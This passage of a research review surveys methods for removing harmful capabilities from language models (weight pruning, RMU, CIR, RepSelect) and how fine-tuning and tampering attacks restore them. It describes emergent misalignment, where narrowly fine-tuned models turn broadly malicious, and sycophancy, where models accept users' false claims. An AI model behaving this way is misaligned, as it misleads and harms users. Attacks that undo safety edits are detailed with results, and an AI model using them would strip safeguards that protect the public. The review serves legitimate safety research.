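After supervised fine-tuning, most of the apparent separability came from refusal. Pruning raised the refusal rate from 46% to 96%, and the benefit shrank once the model could no longer refuse. Pruning could reliably disrupt the answers themselves only from the DPO stage onwards. With a 10-point limit, the last two checkpoints reached 94% and 96%, so the drop from 83% to 73% in the table probably does not mean that reinforcement learning undid the change.

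Orgad and colleagues call this mechanistic compression, and believe that safety training concentrates the production of harmful answers in a smaller and more separable set of weights. However, each later checkpoint has also had more training of other kinds. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning without explicit safety training, is some evidence that general tuning is not enough. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 12% within the 5-point limit. But Mistral differs from the other models in many ways, and the researchers acknowledge that the question needs a controlled experiment.

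Separability also increased with size within the Qwen2.5 family. It was absent at 1.5 billion parameters, involved a significant trade-off at 7 billion, and was greatest at 14 and 32 billion. This is encouraging for larger models, although the trend may not continue.

If safety training creates the separation, it probably separates a way of responding rather than a body of knowledge, because the model already had most of the knowledge after pretraining, and pruning could not cleanly remove the answers at that stage.

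### What the pruned models still know

The pruned models could still recognise and explain harm, which is further evidence that they kept the relevant knowledge. Llama's explanations of why a request was harmful scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before pruning, and those of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 5.0 to 3.9. The models refused nearly all such questions at first, so the researchers prefilled the start of the explanation. Pruning also made judgements of harm less accurate. With its answer prefilled in the same way, Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%.

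Fine-tuning tests this more directly. Training the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers. So few examples could not have taught the models the facts they needed for the wide range of requests in the test. A second model rated how much the answers would help a malicious user, and it scored them lower than those of unpruned models given the same training. Some had the form of a harmful answer but lacked the details. When asked to develop a tool for posting fake reviews, one pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description, while the original model also specified how the tool would work.

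Even harmless fine-tuning weakened the effect of pruning. After training on ordinary instructions, pruned Llama was 88% less harmful than unpruned Llama with the same training, but the difference was only 32% for the largest Qwen model. Pruning therefore looks more like suppression than removal, although it suppresses something beyond refusal.

The researchers also used the method against factual knowledge. They replaced the harmful examples with answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions and tried many settings. In all three models, lowering factual accuracy also lowered the ability to produce harmful answers, roughly in proportion. The method therefore couldn't separate factual knowledge as it had separated harmful answers, which shows that it can't cleanly remove every ability.

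This control is informative, but it targets recall of facts on every subject, which almost any useful answer requires. A narrower body of facts, such as those about one group of viruses, might be easier to separate. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it gives developers little reason to expect it.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also make a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Since a small amount of narrow training changes behaviour on so many subjects, the training probably acts on something the subjects share.

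Orgad and colleagues looked for shared weights using three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one dataset, had it answer 1,000 further prompts, and used those answers to score the weights. They zeroed the selected weights in the original model and fine-tuned this pruned copy on bad advice. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data.

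Pruning before fine-tuning substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three models. In most cases, pruning weights found with one kind of bad advice also reduced the effect of training on another. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on about as well as unpruned models did, so pruning mainly limited how far the behaviour spread. However, pruning with the extreme sports data significantly lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's coding scores.

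An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, also proposed that the compression of harmful ability explains emergent misalignment. Later experiments make this doubtful. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much less than pruning weights chosen to reduce it. Models seem to use largely different weights to comply with harmful requests and to volunteer harmful advice.

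Activations provide a second line of evidence. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity increased most. They then steered the model along each feature's direction and identified the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

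The strongest of these features responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features represent sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes such a character more active because this helps the model predict the training data, and the character then influences answers on other subjects too.

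This explains why a small amount of data can both produce the effect and reverse it. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to about 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though the original problem came from code. The feature could also serve as a warning, because its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the ordinary test still detected no misalignment.

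The evidence that a single feature controls the behaviour is weaker. The ten features had different effects. The toxic persona feature, for example, produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors. The researchers also point out that they already knew which behaviour to look for, that it was easy to detect, and that the fine-tuning was brief. A developer searching for an unknown problem after months of training would find this harder.

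In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering along individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the opposite way brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

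In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Nadaf measured how Qwen2.5-14B's activations changed when the same text appeared to come from a reckless speaker instead of a cautious one. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised the difference with a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The four subspaces overlapped by about 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones. Deleting a shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. Deleting the same subspace from the weight gradients had no effect, which is another case where a finding about activations did not carry over to weights.

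The deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, unlike the pruning by Orgad and colleagues. This may be because deleting a direction blocks every computation that uses it, whereas pruning cuts only some of the connections. Nadaf tested only one model, so it is unclear whether this difference holds for other models.

### Why hazardous knowledge is a harder case

Emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests are behaviours. They determine how a model uses what it knows, so training can change them without changing much of that knowledge. Hazardous knowledge and skills are different because legitimate work often requires them too. A programmer fixing a flaw has to understand how attackers exploit it, and a vaccine researcher has to understand how a virus infects cells.

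Even some behaviours are hard to separate from others. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used B-TAP to reduce factual sycophancy, in which a model accepts a user's false claim. They zeroed 1,000 weights in each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and wordings, and their benchmark scores hardly changed. But they also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and software tools.

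Shapira and colleagues then selected 1,000 weights using only examples in which a model accepted claims from reliable sources. About a third of them were among the weights selected for sycophancy. That overlap is substantial, since even repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of only 70% to 85%. B-TAP protects only abilities that appear in its set of ordinary examples, and that set had not included any corrections from reliable sources.

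Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous virology. If the protected examples include ordinary virology, the method will spare the weights that both kinds depend on, like weight b in the toy case, and much of the dangerous knowledge may remain. If the protected examples leave out ordinary virology, the method may damage the model's knowledge of it. Better scores would not solve this problem, since both kinds of virology would still depend on the same weights.

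Attempts to separate harmful from harmless uses of a subject have had limited success. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark of 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and social engineering. They fine-tuned models on both halves and then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. One method makes the harmful answers less likely while continuing to train on the harmless ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, it reduced the similarity between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12 for harmful questions, but also from 0.70 to 0.09 for harmless ones.

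None of the methods distinguished harmful from harmless uses as well as a model that had trained only on the harmless half. The results depended more on the concept and the model than on the method, which suggests that some concepts are inherently harder to separate. However, these models had learned the answers only recently, through fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining may be more deeply entangled.

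Ronchetti's *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better separation of behaviour, using edits that avoid the main directions in the activations for matched harmless questions. On Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the harmless questions. Effects on hazardous knowledge were smaller. Another version of the method reduced the WMDP cybersecurity score from 41.1% to 39.1% on Gemma-3-4B and from 38.4% to 31.5% on Granite-4.2-3B. These results fit the view that compliance is easier to remove than knowledge, but the comparison is imperfect because the versions and models differ, and compliance on Gemma fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

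Removing a model's ability to write harmful text reduces some dangers more than others. Hate speech takes little specialist knowledge to produce, so a model that can't write it has lost most of that danger. For a biological weapon, the model's knowledge matters more than whether it will write a complete plan. If pruning preserved the model's general ability, someone could still ask it a series of ordinary scientific questions and combine the answers.

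## Why fine-tuning brings a removed capability back

Orgad and colleagues removed most harmful answers by pruning, but fine-tuning on 30 examples largely brought them back. Studies since 2024 have repeatedly found the same weakness in methods that try to remove knowledge, but it was unclear why so little training could reverse the removal. Xiao and colleagues explain it through low-rank structure. They found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions along which activations vary most, and that relearning restores those directions first.

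### The evidence for relearning

When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, the recovery rate on the others was at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining. To test whether the methods had failed only because they also had to preserve the rest of the model, Deeb and Roger made RMU stronger until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%. Fine-tuning still restored high accuracy on the dates of historical events, so the knowledge had survived even though the edit had ruined much else.

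They also built a case in which the facts were certain to still be in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. This cut accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35% and left it at 82% on the others. Relearning quickly brought accuracy on the targeted birthdays back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge even when only some of the birthdays are hidden.

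The results were different when Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, compared with about 25% from guessing if the original model knew nearly every answer. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. In many tests of unlearning, researchers teach a model invented facts before removing them, so these tests may overstate how robust a method is. Even in such tests, relearning often brings the facts back. *BLADE* (2026), which unlearns through low-rank updates, did best of eight methods in one ordinary test on invented facts, but its performance also dropped when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forget set.

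Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They attacked each edited model through its inputs and by tampering with its activations or weights. Some of the results on the biology part of WMDP were:

| Method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
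|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Most of these methods resisted attacks through inputs fairly well, but fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. Only tamper attack resistance kept the score low, and that model's writing was often not fluent.

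A model can seem to resist relearning because it no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports this problem in Llama-3.1-8B. Under a modest relearning attack, a model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and one unlearned with a variant called Adaptive RMU regained 30. Models whose general behaviour had changed greatly regained little because they had already collapsed.

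Brief fine-tuning can fully restore a model even after unlearning has made its performance collapse on both the forget set and the retain set. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports this for some models, and only one case that looked like permanent removal without wider damage. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, concludes that no method it reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

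When fine-tuning brings back a removed capability, the model may be learning it again rather than recovering it. Xu and colleagues' strongest attack trained on the forget set itself, so some of the recovery could be new learning, although the models' internal representations had also stayed largely intact. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret returned within one to three steps of training on it, but the unedited model also needed two steps to reach the same confidence. Stronger evidence that the secret remained is that a probe could still read it perfectly from the edited model. Failed attacks can be just as hard to interpret. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that some attack settings recovered nothing, whichever removal method had been used, and others destroyed the model. Neither result is much evidence about robustness.

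### How RMU hides knowledge

RMU shows how an edit can affect a whole subject without erasing the facts in it. It works on the activations at one chosen layer. Let h(t) be the edited model's activations for a token t and h₀(t) the original model's. Li and colleagues draw a random vector u of length one, keep it fixed, and minimise the sum of two losses:

- The forget loss is the average of ‖h(t) − cu‖² over tokens in hazardous text. It pushes their activations towards the point cu, where the number c sets how far away the point is.
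- The retain loss is α times the average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens in ordinary text. It keeps their activations where they were, and α sets how much this matters.

RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. On Yi-34B, it lowered the WMDP biology score from 75.3% to 30.7%, while the MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%.

Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have difficulty processing the large activations. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues from theory that the shift makes the model less confident about the next token, which leads to wrong or meaningless answers. In both accounts, the edit disrupts the computation at one point and could leave most of the weights that hold the knowledge unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge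 more than unlearns it".

RMU also sends all hazardous text towards the same point, whether the text is about viruses or malware, so one correction might restore knowledge of both. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found evidence of this in models unlearned with closely related methods. Fine-tuning on a few samples related to one of these two subjects also recovered knowledge of the other, while samples unrelated to the forget set recovered nothing. Biology papers are very unlikely to have taught a model cybersecurity, so the fine-tuning must have reversed something the edit had done to both subjects.

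### Which directions change and which return

Xiao and colleagues looked for this common change in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the output of each of its 32 MLP layers on the forget set and computed the principal components v₁, v₂ and so on. They then compared the activations before unlearning (hₒ), after unlearning (hᵤ) and after relearning (hᵣ). For each component, the change ratio is its share of the total movement during unlearning:

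|(hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ| / Σⱼ |(hᵤ − hₒ)·vⱼ|.

The recovery ratio is the fraction of that movement which relearning reverses:

(hᵤ − hᵣ)·vₖ / (hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ.

For example, suppose that unlearning moves the activations along a dominant component from 10 to 2, and relearning moves them back to 9.5. The recovery ratio is 7.5/8, or 94%. Along a minor component, they might go from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.62, a recovery of only 5%. If these were the only two components, the dominant one would account for 95% of the change from unlearning.

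The measurements showed a similar pattern. The first few components took up most of the change, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of it. Minor components changed little and recovered less. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with several unlearning losses, including RMU, with forget sets of different sizes, and with low-rank adapters of rank 8 to 64 in place of full fine-tuning. Restricting the rank of the weight change therefore did not avoid the problem.

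The recovery ratios for minor components are less reliable than those for dominant components because they divide one small number by another, which makes them more sensitive to random variation. The dominant components and the answers recover together, but this correlation does not show that restoring the components restores the answers.

### The recovery formula

Xiao and colleagues derive both patterns mathematically. Write σₖ² for the variance of the original activations along component k. Their first theorem states that, apart from a small error, the average squared movement during unlearning is proportional to this variance:

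average of ((hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ)² ∝ σₖ².

A component with 100 times the variance of another therefore moves ten times as far. Its activations also normally range ten times as widely, so the two components move equally far relative to their usual ranges. This means the case for targeting minor components depends mainly on the second theorem, which concerns recovery.

The second theorem states that after T steps of relearning,

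recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where c is a positive constant (unrelated to the c in RMU). Suppose cσₖ² is 1 for a dominant component and 0.01 for a minor one. Five steps recover 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99%, of the dominant component but only 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 5%, of the minor one. After 100 steps the minor component has recovered 63%, and it takes about 300 steps to reach 95%. By itself, then, the formula promises only a delay. It implies that a patient attacker would eventually recover everything.

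Both theorems assume that the edit is small enough for the activations to respond linearly to changes in the weights:

h(x) ≈ hₒ(x) + J(x)Δθ.

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and J(x) contains the rate at which each activation for text x changes with each weight. This approximation is reasonable for a small edit, and Xiao and colleagues argue that the edit in fragile unlearning has to be small because a larger one would damage the rest of the model.

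To simplify further, the theory assumes that a training step on one text shifts the activations for every other text in the same way. Taken literally, this means unlearning a sentence about a virus would shift the activations for a cake recipe just as much. The theory can therefore suggest which directions an edit will change, but it can't explain how unlearning affects one subject and spares another. It also assumes that the attacker's text has roughly the same dominant directions as the forget set.

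The exponential depends on one more assumption. As gradient descent approaches the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and shrinks faster in directions where the bowl is steeper. The proof shows that the gradients vary more along dominant components, which gives the formula only if more variable gradients also mean a steeper bowl. Xiao and colleagues use this common approximation explicitly elsewhere in the paper. The formula is best read as a simplified model that matches the measurements, rather than a prediction of how many steps an attack will take.

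### Why recovery may stall

Xiao and colleagues give a separate reason why minor components may never fully recover. They divide the activation along a component into a part that texts on the same topic share and a part specific to each text. Let ρ be the shared fraction of the variance. If the attacker trains on B examples at a time, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the gradient is about

√(Bρ/(1 − ρ)).

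With 16 examples and ρ = 0.9, the ratio is 12, so nearly all the examples push the weights the same way. With ρ = 0.01, the ratio is 0.4, and the examples mostly cancel out. More examples would reduce the noise, but the attacker would still learn only the shared part, which is 1% of the variance. The rest differs from fact to fact, so the attacker can learn almost nothing about the facts in V from those in T.

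The argument assumes that the edit scrambled these individual values. If it instead reversed the sign of every activation along one minor direction, each fact's value would change, but a single sign flip, which is a rank-one correction, would restore them all. Low variance might make this correction slow to find, but the facts in T would be enough to find it. Recovery should stall only if the damage differs from fact to fact.

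*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers some independent evidence that shared structure matters. It compared harmless fine-tuning data on the same topic as the forgotten facts with harmless data that had similar sentence structure. The data with similar sentence structure consistently brought back more of the forgotten facts. In one case it needed only a few updates to do so, while the data on the same topic recovered nothing even after many. Many otherwise unrelated facts share sentence structure, and Xiao and colleagues list it among the regularities that dominant components probably represent. However, these experiments used invented facts, so knowledge from pretraining may behave differently.

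### Minor Component Unlearning as a test

If dominant components recover first, an edit that leaves them alone should last longer. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Before computing the forget loss, MCU removes K directions from the activations: their mean direction and their top K − 1 principal components. Changes along these directions then no longer lower the loss, so training has to lower it by changing the activations along other directions.

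They added MCU to RMU and to another loss, MLP Breaking, which trains each MLP output to be perpendicular to the original. Suppose the original output is (10, 1), with the dominant component first. Changing it to (−0.1, 1) makes the dot product zero, which satisfies MLP Breaking even though the minor component has not changed. With the dominant component removed from both outputs, the dot product is 1 × 1 = 1, so the minor component has to change to satisfy the loss.

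The results on WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the benchmark, depend heavily on what MCU is combined with. The best results come from combining it with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which filters common directions out of the gradients.

| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber before relearning | WMDP-Cyber after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
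| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The most informative test of the explanation changed only which directions MCU removed. With CIR in place, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when MCU removed the top 32 directions, 36.9% when it removed 32 from further down the list, and 37.6% when it removed 32 random directions. The last two figures are about the same as for CIR without MCU, so the benefit came from removing the dominant directions. On the biology questions, where K was 8, the corresponding figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%.

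The comparison is flawed because the models started from different accuracies. Those with middle or random directions removed scored about 20% before relearning, below the 25% expected from guessing. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared versions with and without MCU that both started at about 24%. Relearning raised accuracy to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it.

These differences are fairly uncertain. Only a fifth of the 203 questions in the filtered cybersecurity set, about 41, are in V, so each question accounts for about 2.5 percentage points, although scoring by the probability of the right answer smooths this somewhat. The biology results also fell from 36.7% to 24.3% when K rose from 2 to 4, which could mean that two particular directions matter a great deal or that the measurements are noisy. However, adding MCU also lowered accuracy after relearning in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B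 on all three datasets.

On plain RMU, MCU lowered the relearned score on historical dates from 64.3% to 54.9% but barely helped with cybersecurity, probably because it restricts only one side of the weight update. For one training example, the update to a matrix is proportional to gaᵀ, where a is the input to the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. MCU removes dominant directions from the forget loss, which affects g, but a can still lie mostly along directions that many texts share. In an approximation that Xiao and colleagues use to explain CIR, the speed of relearning depends on the product of the variances on the two sides. Restricting only the output side, rather than filtering both sides as CIR does, could therefore leave a change that is still quick to reverse.

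Excluding dominant directions is probably not the only way to slow relearning. Xiao and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the removal. Combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, it gave a score of 28.5% on WMDP-Cyber after relearning, compared with 31.6% with MCU (lower is better). MCU did better on the biology questions and historical dates.

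Another attack trained the edited model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. Someone who already has the original would have no reason to do this, but it tests whether the edit survives training that targets activations directly. The cybersecurity score rose only from 25.8% to 28.7% with MCU, but from 19.1% to 35.8% with CIR alone.

### Why concentration cuts both ways

Many hazardous texts share the same dominant directions, so a change learned from a few of them affects the rest. This concentration makes unlearning fast, but it also lets an attacker who has only some of the texts reverse the change for the others. Avoiding these directions also slows unlearning. In the comparison at equal starting accuracy, training on cybersecurity took 208 steps with MCU and 96 without it, and training on biology took 231 steps with MCU and 154 without it.

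How easily fine-tuning restores a direction probably depends more on how many kinds of request share it than on its variance. The refusal direction that Reblitz-Richardson studied in OLMo-3 has low variance, yet changing it disables refusal for many different requests. A developer who picked directions to remove only by their low variance could still choose one that an attacker can easily restore.

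If minor components really are specific to individual facts, an edit confined to them may miss any fact that the developer did not list. Xiao and colleagues unlearned every fact that they later tested, including those in V, so their results do not show whether MCU also removes hazardous knowledge missing from the forget set. RMU's broader edit may do better. Li and colleagues tested RMU on 122 sensitive biology questions kept out of the public benchmark, and the model's accuracy on them was similar to its accuracy on the public questions both before and after unlearning. Developers cannot list every dangerous fact, so they may have to rely partly on shared directions, even though an attacker can use them too.

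## Removal that avoids the shared directions

Fine-tuning first restores the directions that many texts share, so an edit that avoids those directions should be harder to reverse. Minor Component Unlearning avoids them on one side of the weight update. CIR and its successor, RepSelect, avoid them on both sides, and RepSelect kept hazardous facts suppressed through attacks that largely reversed the effects of standard methods. A separate study in November 2026 tested about ten ways of removing a capability and found none that would make an open-weight model safe. It did not test CIR or RepSelect, so the two results are compatible.

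### Filtering both sides of the update

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight update that would make a small Llama model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They then compared it with the updates for other sentences. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only 0.54 for the original fact in German and 0.16 in Russian. Unlearning the capital of France would therefore affect a different fact in the same wording more than the same fact in another language.

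The weight update gaᵀ is the product of the output gradient g and the input activations a, which both lie largely along directions that many texts share. Suppose a = (10, 1) and g = (5, 1), where the first component of each is along the shared direction. The rows of gaᵀ are then (50, 5) and (10, 1). Removing the shared part of g alone leaves the rows (0, 0) and (10, 1), and the largest entry, 10, still responds to the shared direction in the input. Removing the shared part of both vectors leaves only the 1 in the bottom-right corner.

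CIR avoids the shared directions in every MLP matrix it trains. Before computing the update, it subtracts the part of each activation and gradient vector that lies along the average and the top principal components (24 for activations and 36 for gradients). Sondej and Yang combined CIR with the MLP Breaking loss.

They also found that an edit lasts longer if it barely disturbs the rest of the model. In 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning reversed only the unlearning that took place after the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They found this threshold by trial and error, as the highest one that fitted the pattern, so its exact value means little.

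In the main comparison, Sondej and Yang stopped CIR once the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but let it rise by 3% for two older methods. They then fine-tuned each model on other hazardous facts. CIR still lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the better older method on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because the older methods achieved so little. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so with a ratio of 80, the better older method lowered biology accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The test sets were also small, with about 22 questions on biology and 33 on cybersecurity.

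The independent relearning test by Xiao, Xu and colleagues is more informative. CIR made a large difference in that test, but the final cybersecurity score was still well above chance. Some of that gap may come from questions whose answers are easy to guess. In the original experiments, the attack raised accuracy on 21 cybersecurity questions, and the right answer was the longest option in 52% of them.

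CIR relies on the assumption that whatever many texts share is irrelevant to the target. This is reasonable for a specific fact, but Sondej and Yang point out that it may fail for a tendency such as deceptiveness, because the directions behind a tendency may be common in ordinary text.

### How RepSelect computes an edit

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, simplified the method to a single update and tried it on tendencies as well as facts. It has four steps:

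1. Train a temporary low-rank adapter for one pass through the forget set, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour more readily.
2. With the adapter active, add up the gradients that would make the forget-set answers less likely. This gives one matrix G for each MLP weight matrix W. Then discard the adapter.
3. Compute the strongest k pieces of G's singular value decomposition, where k is normally 512. If their singular values are λ₁ to λₖ, multiply the part of G along the i-th input direction by λₖ/λᵢ. Then do the same for the output directions.
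4. Subtract αG′ from W, where G′ is the damped matrix and α sets the strength of the edit.

The adapter matters when a model does not normally show the behaviour, because without it the gradients might mostly reflect something harmless. Leaving it out made little difference for WMDP facts, which the model already gives readily, but reduced the improvement by 14% to 66% on the other three datasets.

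For example, suppose G has singular values of 100, 10 and 1, and k is 3. The damping factors are then 1/100, 1/10 and 1. Damping the input side turns all three values into 1. Damping the output side multiplies by the same factors again, which gives 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The originally strongest direction's share of the update's squared size falls from 99% to 0.01%. Directions outside the top k don't change.

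There is a good argument for an update of this kind. Suppose that a change of size x along some direction weakens the unwanted answers by gx, where g is now a single number, and causes cx²/2 of damage on the retain set. For a fixed total damage, the best x for each direction is proportional to g/c. If g is 100 and c is 10,000 for one direction, and both are 1 for another, the update should move a hundredth as far along the first as along the second.

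Because c depends on the retain set, the argument supports measuring the directions there. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a version that does this and divides by the squares of the singular values, though their main experiments used the older version described in the steps above. In one test on facts about real people, the answer probability after relearning was 23.8% with directions from the retain set and 37.5% with directions from the forget set, both using squared values.

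### Where the edits and the attacks fall

To explain why other methods fail, Sondej and colleagues examined layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. They sorted the directions in its MLP input activations by variance on hazardous biology text (the forget set). They then measured the share of total variance each group of directions accounted for on that text and on ordinary biology text from the web (the retain set).

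| Directions | Share of forget-set variance | Share of retain-set variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

The paper reports that the top 50 directions hold 36% of the retain-set variance. The 36% seems to be a share of the variance within the 400 directions in the table, since the top 100 hold only about 14% of the total variance.

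Sondej and colleagues describe the top directions as shared with ordinary text and the lower ones as specific to the forget set. Their examples support this, with top directions corresponding to common words and broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", and lower ones responding to sentences about particular laboratory techniques. But the ratios in the table count against it, because hazardous text stands out most from ordinary text along the top directions. The case for damping does not depend on this description, because changing a top direction disturbs ordinary biology text more than changing a lower one. Each of the top ten directions holds about 0.45% of the retain-set variance on average, compared with 0.04% for each of the last hundred.

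They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model on the forget set for 50 steps. Within the analysed directions, the top 50 contained 34% of the squared size of the attacker's weight change. The share was 33% to 41% for standard unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. A change spread evenly over 400 directions would have 12.5% in the top 50. In Qwen3.5-9B, the share was 50% to 62% for the attacker and the standard methods, and about 4% for RepSelect.

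The standard methods concentrate on the same directions as an attacker, while RepSelect mostly uses others. This is good evidence that RepSelect edits the weights differently, but it does not show that an attacker can't also change them along the directions RepSelect uses. In Llama, two thirds of the attacker's change within the analysed directions lay outside the top 50.

### Results after relearning

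The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. The five targets were the biology and cybersecurity facts in WMDP, facts about famous people, answers that assist animal abuse, and sycophancy. Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five standard methods, including RMU, and limited every method to the same small change in the model's predictions on ordinary text. The attacker then fine-tuned each model for ten passes on examples outside the test set. The score is the average probability per token that the model gives to the unwanted answer, so lower is better.

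In all 15 combinations of model and target, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best standard method did. For biology facts in Llama, the best standard method was NPO (negative preference optimisation), which lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the original model. After the attacker's fine-tuning, the original model scored 16.8%, NPO 14.8% and RepSelect 3.8%. RepSelect's drop of 13 points was 6.5 times NPO's drop of 2 points.

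The results for harmful tendencies are much weaker than the ratios suggest. After relearning, the Llama model edited against animal abuse gave harmful answers a probability of 17.8% per token, compared with 15.6% for the original model before any attack. For Qwen, the figures were 18.3% and 12.8%. RepSelect did better than the alternatives on this target, but the attacker still recovered everything the edit had removed.

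Sondej and colleagues reply that small reductions per token compound over a long answer. If each token's probability falls by 13%, the probability of a given 50-token answer falls to 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of what it was. But this calculation applies to one exact wording, and a model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways, so the total probability of a harmful answer may fall by much less than a factor of a thousand.

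The edits did little damage to general ability. MMLU scores fell by at most half a percentage point in the three models, for instance from 64.0% to 63.8% in Llama. An average over all subjects could hide some damage to knowledge of virology, but Llama's continuations of ordinary biology text matched the originals about as well as before.

Several other attacks on the biology facts in Llama recovered even less than fine-tuning on related facts:

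- Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits, which can restore what other unlearning methods suppress, left the answer probability at 1.9% and 2.0%. It had been 2.0% before any attack.
- Fine-tuning on harmless biology text gave 2.1%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text gave 2.0%.
- One adaptive attacker, who knew how RepSelect works, applied the same damping to the attack's own updates. In a separate comparison, this raised the probability from 1.7% to 2.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.3%.
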